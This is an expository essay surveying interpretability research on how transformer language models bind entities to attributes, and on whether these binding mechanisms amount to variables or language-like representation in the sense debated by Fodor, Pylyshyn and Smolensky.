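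A transformer has separate vectors for each token, but to understand "Ann and Bo live in Rome and Oslo respectively", it still has to connect Oslo's vectors with Bo's. Matching each city with the nearest name would fail here, because Bo is the nearest name to both. The mechanisms researchers have found mostly add tags and match them, although a tensor product of people and cities would also solve the problem.

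### Tags for names and cities

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models add a tag, or binding ID, to the vectors for each name and each city. If *e* is the entity and *a* the attribute in pair number *k*, their vectors are

f_E(e) + b_E(k) and f_A(a) + b_A(k),

where the first term gives the content and the second is the tag. Ann and Rome get the tags for pair 1, and Bo and Oslo get those for pair 2. To answer a question about Bo, the model finds the city whose tag matches Bo's.

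If this is right, replacing the vectors for "Oslo" with those for "Lima" from another text, where Lima is also the second city mentioned, should make the model place Bo in Lima, because the new vectors carry the same tag. LLaMA-30B behaved this way on similar texts about people living in national capitals.

Feng and Steinhardt then changed the tags and left the content alone. They averaged the difference between the vectors for second and first attributes over 500 samples. In our example, adding this difference to Rome's vectors and subtracting it from Oslo's should swap the two tags. They did the same for entities, and measured how often the model still gave the answer that fitted the original text:

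| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the attributes' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the entities' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

Scores near 0% mean that the model consistently swapped the two cities, because a model that had lost track of who lives where would be right about half the time.

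The tags don't just record where a token appears in the text. LLaMA applies position information separately at each layer, so the researchers could make the model process a vector as if it were at a different position. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people had almost no effect, and swapping those of the attributes had a small effect, mostly because the model is slightly biased towards later attributes, whoever they belong to.

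The tags also aren't a fixed set of labels. When researchers erased the difference between two tags in LLaMA-13B, accuracy fell to chance. They then added new tags made by mixing the differences among three ordinary ones. The model could use these mixtures, even ones with negative amounts of an ordinary tag, as long as the two new tags were far enough apart. When they were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%.

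Tags taken from one task often work in another. In texts about three people and their capitals, accuracy was about 30% without tags or with random ones. The task's own tags restored it to 88%, and tags from a task about coloured shapes restored it to 71%.

But models don't always use separate tags. For multiple-choice questions, Feng and Steinhardt gave the model Tulu-13B a list of options such as "C: Negative, A: Positive". They then replaced the vectors for the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it with those from a list where "Negative" had the label A. This almost completely switched the model's answers. The word and its place were the same in both lists, so the vectors must have contained the label itself. In our example, this would be like writing "Bo" directly into Oslo's vectors.

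### First, second, third

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied what the tags encode. They gave models lists of seven items, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and asked what a particular box contained. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the vectors for the box's name in the question lay along one direction, roughly in the order the boxes were listed.

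Moving a vector along this direction changed the answer. In our example, one step from Ann should give Bo's city, and two steps should give the city of the third person on the list. The steps weren't perfectly even. In one test that started from the coffee, the answers were stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, so the model repeated the map and skipped the coat after it.

Adding filler words before the list moved every item to a later position in the text but hardly changed the items' places along the direction, so the direction tracks the order of the items rather than the number of tokens before them. It still tracked order when the text mentioned apples and boxes without saying that one was in the other. Dai and colleagues therefore seem to have found a counter that the model uses for binding, rather than a record of the relation "is in".

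### Looking back twice

Knowing that Bo and Oslo both come second doesn't yet explain how the model gets from one to the other. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Applied to Ann and Bo, the steps are roughly these:

1. Ann and Bo get order tags for "first person" and "second person", and Rome and Oslo get tags for "first city" and "second city".
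2. Attention copies Bo's tag into the vector for "Oslo", where it serves as an address. Stored next to it is a payload, Oslo's own tag.
3. When the question mentions Bo, another copy of Bo's tag reaches the last token. This copy is a pointer.
4. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings back the payload, "second city".
5. That payload becomes the pointer in a second lookback, which finds the second city and brings back "Oslo".

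It is useful to store an address with anything that might matter later, because a model processes text from left to right and reaches these details before it reaches the question.

To test the last two steps, we can run the model on a second text, "Bo lives in Lima, Ann lives in Cairo", and again ask where Bo lives. We then put the last token's vector from this run into the original run. If the vector already contains the answer, the model should output "Lima". If it contains only "first city", the model should output "Rome", the first city in the original text, which is wrong for Bo in both texts.

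Prakash and colleagues ran this test on 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. Between layers 34 and 52, the edit consistently produced the equivalent of "Rome". After layer 56, it produced the equivalent of "Lima" in every case. The "Rome" result is strong evidence for a pointer, because a vector that stored either text's answer would not produce it.

If the text continues "then Bo moved to Lima", the model also has to replace the old binding. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) identifies a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that passes on the updated binding and uses it when the model is asked about the entity. In Llama models the binding is encoded mainly in the vectors that attention searches (the keys), while in Gemma models it also shows clearly in the vectors that do the searching (the queries).

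### Three ways to find Oslo

Most of this evidence comes from texts with only two or three entities. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on lists of up to 20 groups, and found that they use two other mechanisms besides order.

The positional mechanism identifies the second group as the one in question and retrieves the city from it. The lexical mechanism uses the name "Bo" to retrieve the city bound to it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer and leads back to it.

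The last of these helps the model answer questions like "Who lives in Oslo?", though it sounds circular. "Bo" comes before "Oslo" in the text, and a token can't attend to later ones, so Bo's vector can't contain anything about Oslo. But Oslo's vector can store a pointer to Bo. The "Oslo" in the question picks up this pointer from the earlier "Oslo", and the last token then follows it to "Bo".

To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers used pairs of texts like these:

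| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, Rome | Bo, Oslo | Cy, Lima | Dee, Cairo | Where does Dee live? |
| Other text | Bo, Rome | Ann, Lima | Cy, Oslo | Dee, Cairo | Where does Ann live? |

They took the last token's vector from the run on the other text, just before the model retrieved the answer, and put it into the original run. The positional mechanism should give Oslo, the second city in the original text. The lexical mechanism should give Rome, because Ann lives there in the original text. The reflexive mechanism should give Lima, because the vector contains a pointer to Lima. If the edit does nothing, the answer remains Cairo.

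"Lima" could also mean that the vector already contained the answer. The researchers ruled this out by using an answer that didn't appear in the original text. The model didn't produce that answer when they edited this layer, but did when they edited the next one. So the vector at this layer held a pointer, which had nothing to point to because the answer was missing from the text, and the vector at the next layer held the answer itself.

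Blocking attention gave further evidence that the mechanisms differ. For questions like "Who lives in Oslo?", accuracy fell to 6% when the question's "Oslo" couldn't attend to the earlier "Oslo" and the token after it. For a type of question the lexical mechanism can handle, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the queried word couldn't attend to any of the earlier entities, because that mechanism needs only the word itself.

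How much each mechanism contributes depends on the number of groups. As the lists grew from 3 groups to 20, the positional mechanism stayed influential at both ends of the list but grew steadily weaker in the middle. With 20 groups, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. The other two mechanisms matter most there. The lexical mechanism dominates when the answer comes last in its group, as in "Where does Bo live?", and the reflexive mechanism dominates when the answer comes first, as in "Who lives in Oslo?" Padding the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences until they were as long as the 20-group lists changed little, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text.

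### Predicting the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve N, so it also boosts groups near i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P. Each square bracket is 1 for the group it names and 0 for all others. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the place in the list.

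Each city's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so cities with similar scores have similar probabilities. Suppose position gives the tenth city a score of 2 and the ninth a score of 1.9. The tenth is then e^0.1 ≈ 1.1 times as probable as the ninth. If the lexical mechanism adds 3 to the tenth city's score, the tenth becomes e^3.1 ≈ 22 times as probable as the ninth.

The researchers fitted the formula to edited runs of Gemma-2-2B and tested it on combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R that they had left out. A score of 1 means that the predicted probabilities match the model's exactly:

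| Version of the formula | Answer comes first in its group | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, with no spread to nearby groups | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

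Gur-Arieh and colleagues say the full formula has 95% agreement with the model. This figure measures the similarity between two sets of probabilities, not the share of answers the formula predicts correctly. Still, the full formula does far better than the older picture of exact positions, which on average does slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely.

### A grid for people and relations

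An order tag for each pair isn't enough if the text gives more than one fact about each person. In "Ann was born in Lima and lives in Rome. Bo was born in Cairo and lives in Oslo", both Cairo and Oslo belong to the second person. The model also has to record which relation each city stands in:

| | Born in | Lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Lima | Rome |
| Bo | Cairo | Oslo |

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) report in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that models encode something like this table. They wrote short stories about three entities with four relations each, such as where people were born, where they lived, and which cities they loved and disliked. They then fitted a linear probe to the vectors for each story's twelve attributes, taken from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Two to five dimensions were enough to recover both the entity's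 number and the relation's number almost perfectly. Plotting the two strongest dimensions gave a rough grid, with a cell for each combination of entity and relation.

A probe fitted to row and column numbers is likely to produce a grid, so the results of editing the vectors are better evidence. When the researchers moved an attribute's vector around this plane, the model's score for that attribute as an answer was highest in the proper cell and fell smoothly outside it. Disturbing the vectors within the plane also reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little or no effect.

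The questions left the relation unstated, in the style of "like Ann to Lima, Bo to?" To answer, the model has to take the column from "Lima" and the row from "Bo", which gives Cairo. Shifting the code for "Lima" in the question by one column should change the answer to Oslo. In the real stories, such shifts lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer expected after the shift.

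The columns reflect the meaning of relations as well as their count. Jobs that a person "works as" and "serves as" had similar codes, while jobs that the person "hates being" had different ones. The grid also changes with the subject matter. A probe fitted to stories about one subject often did poorly on another until Dai and colleagues corrected for the average difference between the two sets of vectors. But they calculated this difference separately for each cell, which would help to line up almost any two sets of codes, so the improvement is weak evidence for a common grid.

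### A crowded line of facts

Order tags could count names or facts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) tests this with lists in which one fact has two subjects. In "Ann and Bo live in Rome. Cy lives in Oslo", Cy is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In 96% to 99% of cases, the last token's vector after a question about someone like Cy was closer to the usual vector for the fact's place in the list than to the one for the name's place.

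Zhou proposes that this vector is approximately a sum,

h = c + a_p + ε,

where c depends on the text, a_p is an address for the fact in place *p*, and ε is noise. If every text uses the same addresses, the step from the first fact to the second should also be the same. Zhou measured the average step on one set of lists and added it to the vector after questions about new lists of four facts, with new names and new answers. In our example, a question about Ann should then get the answer "Oslo".

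Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended answer in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random steps almost never produced it. Replacing the vector with the model's own vector for the other question produced it in 92% to 97% of cases. The shared address therefore explains most of what happens in Qwen but much less in Llama.

In lists of up to eight facts, the addresses lie along a line, and neighbouring addresses are closer together later in the list, which makes noise more likely to cause confusion between them. Suppose that the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 1 and the model reads whichever address is nearest. Noise then carries the vector past the midpoint between two addresses about 2% of the time if they are 4 units apart, 16% if they are 2 units apart, and 31% if they are 1 unit apart.

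The edits fit this account. After allowing for differences between models, the distance from an address to its nearest neighbour explained 82% of the variation in how often an edit reached that address. The first fact was the easiest to reach, the middle ones were harder, and in most lists the last was slightly easier than the middle ones. People show a similar pattern when they recall lists.

Zhou also followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training. After 5 billion tokens, its vectors seemed to depend on the person in the question. By 42 billion tokens, they depended on the order of the facts, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly.

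### Which mistakes should we expect?

Each mechanism should fail in its own way, and researchers have seen most of these failures, though usually after editing the model:

| Mechanism | Predicted mistake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Binding tags | Guessing between people whose tags are similar | Appears when experimenters move two tags together |
| Order of mention | Giving a neighbour's attribute, especially in the middle of a long list | Common in edited runs |
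| Lexical | Failing if the name it looks for isn't in the text | In edited runs, the model falls back on position |
| Reflexive | Failing if the answer it points to isn't in the text | The same |
| Lookback | Failing if the pointer and address don't match | Appears when experimenters replace only one of them |
| Cells | Confusing two attributes of the same person | Occurs in some unedited runs |

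Gur-Arieh and colleagues found evidence of confusion among middle items when they set the mechanisms against each other. Many of the wrong answers came from groups close to the one that position pointed to. But in an ordinary run all three mechanisms point to the same group, so the lexical and reflexive ones can correct an imprecise position signal. In one set of tests, accuracy was 98% before the researchers blocked anything. A model can therefore have badly crowded order tags and still answer nearly every question about a short, tidy list.

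Longer texts may remove this protection. When the researchers put up to 500 tokens of irrelevant text between groups, the lexical mechanism weakened. In the longest texts, position also carried almost no information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often make poor use of information in the middle of long documents. This is plausible, but their texts were simple lists with filler, and real documents may cause other problems.

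Even without any editing, Qwen has made the mistake that cells predict. Zhou gave it lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Alice carries the pear", along with similar facts about Bob. When asked what someone ate, Qwen sometimes named what that person was carrying, so its answer matched the right person but the wrong relation.

The lexical mechanism should also have trouble when two people share a name, as in a text about one Ann in Rome and another in Lima. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used only distinct names within each text, so their experiments don't test this. Feng and Steinhardt tested sentences such as "Carol from Italy likes arts" and "Carol from Japan likes hunting", and LLaMA answered almost perfectly when the question gave both the name and the country. But order tags may have been enough to keep only two such sentences apart.

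## Does entity binding show variables and sentence-like structure?

A language model that reads "Bo lives in Oslo" could have handled "Bo lives in Lima" or "Dee lives in Oslo" just as well. This freedom to pair anyone with any city makes binding look like evidence for a language of thought. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Sentence-like thought needs variables, which any suitable value can fill.
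2. Language models bind arbitrary entities to arbitrary attributes, so they have variables.
3. Language models therefore have at least one component of a language of thought.

Programmers and logicians mean different things by "variable". In a program, a variable is a name for a place in memory that holds a value, so "x = 7" puts 7 in the place called x. In logic, "everyone who lives in Rome speaks Italian" becomes "for every x, if x lives in Rome, then x speaks Italian", where x stands for nobody in particular. The binding experiments test only for variables in the programmer's sense.

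Binding tags, as Feng and Steinhardt formally define them, come close to that kind of variable. The definition requires a function Γ that turns any entity *e* and tag *k* into a vector. If experimenters replace the vector for entity number *k* with Γ(*e*, *k*), the model should answer as if the text had named *e* there. The tag then works like the name of a memory location, and *e* is the value currently stored there. Tags also partly carry over from one task to another, so they don't seem to depend much on what they are attached to.

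### How networks learn to use variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch to find the value of a variable in small programs. In a shortened example, "k = 2, b = 7, j = k, w = j", the network has to find w by following w to j, j to k and k to 2, while ignoring b. The real programs have sixteen assignments, with chains of up to four steps and other chains that serve as distractions.

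At first, the network guessed digits and was right 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network had learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, where long chains tend to start. It learned to follow the chains only much later, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%.

To find out how it did this, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain and copied vectors from that run into the original one. The number moved from one assignment to the next through successive layers, and a single attention head helped with the second and third steps. The network also kept numbers and variable names in separate parts of its vectors. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time.

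This is close to a programmer's variable, in a network that nobody designed to have variables. But when the answer was on the first line, the network still mostly used its shortcut of taking the number straight from there without following the chain.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what kind of training produces such mechanisms. Their networks saw one example of a pattern and had to complete another. After "cat dog cat, pen cup" the answer is "pen", and after "cat dog dog, pen cup" it is "cup", though the networks saw arbitrary tokens instead of words. Li and Webb averaged the vectors for the example's third token over many prompts with each pattern, then exchanged one average for the other. If a network stores the pattern separately from the words, it should now complete the other pattern. How often this happened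 depended on how varied the training data were:

| What varied in training | Little variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2 patterns: 5% | 10 patterns: 95% |
| Tokens that always play the same part, with 100 tokens | All: about 0% | None: 98% |

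When each token always had the same role in training, the network still got nearly all ordinary test prompts right. It failed when Li and Webb swapped the roles, because it had learned which tokens go where instead of the pattern. A network without variables can therefore seem to use them when it is tested on familiar material.

Li and Webb found a similar result for binding, using prompts like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Swapping the average vectors for "first pair" and "second pair" produced the other person's attribute 100% of the time. This fell to 44% when each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. A plain network without attention also reached 100%, so Li and Webb conclude that varied data matter more than the transformer's design.

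However, the two pairs always occupy the same positions in these five-token prompts, so the tag may only mean something like "answer with the fourth token". It would then depend on the words' positions, though not on the words themselves.

### Order or role?

In larger language models, tags mostly record the order in which entities are mentioned, and "second" isn't a role in the way that "teacher" is. This is only weak evidence against the claim that models have variables, because a computer's memory addresses are also just numbers in order. Those addresses can serve as variables because each can hold any value, so the test for a language model is whether its tags can do the same.

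A better objection is that the tags blur into each other. A language model reading a long list tends to confuse nearby items more often than distant ones, whereas a computer is no more likely to confuse address 6 with address 7 than with address 60. In Dai and colleagues' earlier study of boxes and their contents, each place in the list covers a stretch of a continuous direction. Equal steps along this direction can land in the same stretch twice or jump over one, which explains why the model sometimes repeated an item and skipped the next.

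Dai and colleagues later found a grid for stories, with a row for each person and a column for each relation, that comes closer to recording roles. The columns follow the order in which a story introduces the relations. To check whether they merely record word order, the researchers shuffled the facts about the second and third people, so that Bo's home might come before his birthplace. A probe fitted to the unshuffled stories still recovered the original columns fairly well (an R² of about 0.8), and edits still changed the answers. So each column seems to correspond to a relation, wherever the fact appears. The study doesn't cover entities that change roles, as in "Ann taught Bo. Bo lives in Oslo", where Bo is first the attribute and then the entity.

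### Reading out statements

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that linear probes could recover the current properties and relations of entities from two early transformers. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to read out whole statements, such as "lives in (Ann, Italy)". Each of their texts gives the country, job and favourite food of two people, for a total of six statements.

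Linear probes first pick out the names, countries, jobs and foods from the activations of the model, Tulu-2-13B. The harder part is matching each attribute to a person. For this, the researchers erased the difference between the two people's tags, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then nudged a name's vector in some direction *x* and a country's vector in some direction *y*. If *F*(*x*, *y*) is the average probability of the right answers, the second derivatives

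H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF

show which directions restore the binding when combined. The 50 strongest of the 5,120 dimensions were enough. The finished probe gives each attribute to the person whose vector matches it best in those dimensions.

The researchers fitted the probes only to simple sentences, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of the stories. They compared the results with simply asking the model:

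| Text | All six statements right, probes | All six right, asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 97% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% |
| Simple sentences after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 7% |

Getting all six right is a strict test. A more lenient score divides the number of statements in both lists by the number in at least one. On this measure, the probes score 0.90 on the stories and 0.78 on the Spanish ones. With 50 random dimensions, they score only 0.33 on the simple sentences, the same as finding all six attributes but giving three of them to the wrong person (3 shared statements out of 9), so the binding dimensions matter. The result for "Always answer the opposite." suggests that the instruction changes the model's answers without changing its record of who lives where.

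But the probes don't read the predicate "lives in" from the model. Each kind of attribute goes with exactly one predicate in these texts, so the researchers could infer "lives in" from the presence of a country. If a text said that Ann avoids Italy, the probes would presumably still output "lives in (Ann, Italy)". The matching score is also symmetric, so it couldn't show which of two people taught the other. The same method could produce statements like "sits in (Bo, chair 2)" from a seating chart, so the sentence-like form of the output isn't evidence that the model's internal format is sentence-like.

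### Who taught whom?

Binding alone can't distinguish maps from sentences. A seating chart is a kind of map, but it has variables of a sort, because any guest can take any chair. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, requires more of language-like representations. They must have parts that act as subjects and predicates, and these parts must combine into simple sentences, which must in turn combine into complex ones. "Ann taught Bo" and "Bo taught Ann" are a good first test, because they have the same parts but different meanings.

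*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo et al., 2025) compared sentences like "the lawyer saved the author" with two variants. "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the roles but changes the grammar, and "the author saved the lawyer" keeps the grammar but swaps the roles. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the original sentence's vector was closer to that of the role-swapped sentence than to that of the passive one. People rated the passive sentence as more similar to the original.

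Overall similarity depends on every dimension of a vector, so the models might still encode the roles in a few of them. Denning and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, using twelve constructions such as "it was the milk that the man gave the woman". They found little evidence of roles in the activation vectors.

This result is weaker than it looks, because a linear classifier can't do the task properly even if the model encodes roles perfectly. Let A and A′ be the vectors for "the man gave the woman the milk" and "the woman gave the man the milk", and let B and B′ be the vectors for their passive versions. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the difference between two vectors and adds a constant. The result should be positive for A − B and A′ − B′, where the giver is the same, and negative for A − B′ and A′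 − B. But

(A − B) + (A′ − B′) = (A − B′) + (A′ − B),

so the two scores that should be positive have the same total as the two that should be negative. The classifier can get at most three of the four right. Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello failed for the same reason.

Denning and colleagues found attention heads in BERT that tracked who did what to whom across different constructions. This is probably the best evidence here that a model represents asymmetric roles, though BERT is a small model from 2018.

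Zhang and McCoy's probes recovered subjects and objects from newer models, but the subject always came first, so the probes may have relied on word order. They also had models complete the text "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". The right answer is "linguist", but a model could also produce it by naming the only other person in the text.

### Nesting, "not" and "every"

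In "Dee doubts that Ann taught Bo", one statement fills a role inside another. Tensor products allow this because the code for a whole statement can serve as a filler, but Zhang and McCoy leave syntax trees to future work. The network in Wu and colleagues' study follows chains of up to four steps through a program. This doesn't require storing one structure inside another, because each line is a separate assignment that can be looked up in turn.

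The binding experiments provide even less evidence about negation and quantification, because they use almost only simple positive statements. Language models' ability to write sentences with "not" and "every" and answer questions about them doesn't settle how they represent such sentences. One could test negation with "Bo does not live in Oslo". If Oslo still gets a tag that links it to Bo, something else must mark the link as false, and experimenters could look for that marker and try moving it to another fact.

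Dai and colleagues compare their grid to discourse representation theory, a linguistic theory that would give a text about a table and a brush a letter for each, such as *x* and *y*. These letters can keep track of who or what the text has mentioned, much as pronouns do. Quantification needs the logician's kind of variable, like the *x* in "for every *x*". A model that can use such tags for Ann and Bo might still have no variable of that kind.

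### Fodor and Pylyshyn against Smolensky

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network either isn't systematic or merely implements a symbol system, and they meant this dilemma to cover any success a network might have. Wu and colleagues note that Gary Marcus and others later made a similar argument about variable binding.

Smolensky thought there was a third possibility. In a tensor product code, the vector for "Ann taught Bo" is the sum of one vector for Ann as teacher and another for Bo as pupil. A network that has the vectors for these people and roles can also store "Bo taught Ann". But the network computes with the individual numbers in the vector, none of which is a symbol for Ann. Smolensky concluded that symbolic rules describe such a network only approximately, much as Newton's laws approximate quantum mechanics.

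Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the network doesn't actually contain the parts of such a sum. A classical computer that stores a sentence also stores its words, but the network stores only the total. We can split that total up in many ways, and it is hard to see how parts that exist only in our description could cause anything.

Zhang and McCoy's work bears on this objection, because they propose that tensor products explain why several methods for studying language models succeed. One such method, the sparse autoencoder, often finds separate directions for things like "actor as subject" and "actor as object". Zhang and McCoy calculated such directions from a fitted tensor product code by combining a vector for the word with one that picks out the role. The resulting autoencoders reproduced 96% of the variation in the models' vectors on average, nearly as much as trained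 ones. If the proposal is right, the two directions for "actor" are built partly from the same vector for the word.

The other method is patching, where experimenters replace an activation with one from a run on a different text. For the text about the linguist and the student, the replacement might come from a version with an actor instead of the linguist. Zhang and McCoy think this works because the two activations differ only in what fills the subject role. Instead of running the model on a second text, they calculated that difference from the fitted code and used it to construct the replacement activation. Across layers and words, the effects of using these constructed activations correlated with those of ordinary patching at above 0.999 in all three models they tested.

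When experimenters change one part of the sum, the model responds as if one word had changed. The part therefore seems to have effects of its own, which counts against Fodor and McLaughlin. Swapping binding tags provides similar evidence.

The result is weaker evidence for tensor products in particular. In the patching experiment, the fitted code had 128 numbers for each word and four for each role, enough to give all 82 words and three roles independent vectors. A plain list of pairings would therefore fit just as well. The same is true of the larger tensor product probes on Othello-GPT. The exploratory test is better evidence, because the fitted codes still worked on pairings that Zhang and McCoy had left out of the fitting.

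It is less clear whether the models merely implement a symbol system. If they did, we should be able to predict their behaviour from the symbolic description, apart from random slips. But errors in long lists depend on how close together the tags lie, and Wu and colleagues' network treats the first line of a program differently from the rest. Smolensky's picture seems to fit these cases better. A defender of the classical view could attribute them to hardware limits, as one might with human memory, but then much of the explanation would depend on the hardware.

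Fodor combined the claim that thought uses language-like representations with the claim that the brain processes them digitally. Piccinini separates the two, arguing that neuroscience rules out digital processing in human brains but leaves room for a "nonclassical" language of thought. Blurred tags would also fit a nonclassical version, if language models turn out to have predicates and nested structures.

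Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted to know why thought is systematic. Li and Webb's results suggest that the variety of the training data can decide whether a network of a given design is systematic, an answer Fodor and Pylyshyn probably wouldn't have liked. A network trained on only 100 tokens, each of which always played the same part, couldn't handle them with the parts swapped, like someone who can think that Ann taught Bo but not that Bo taught Ann. A network of the same design with a much larger vocabulary could handle the swap, although each token still played only one part in training.
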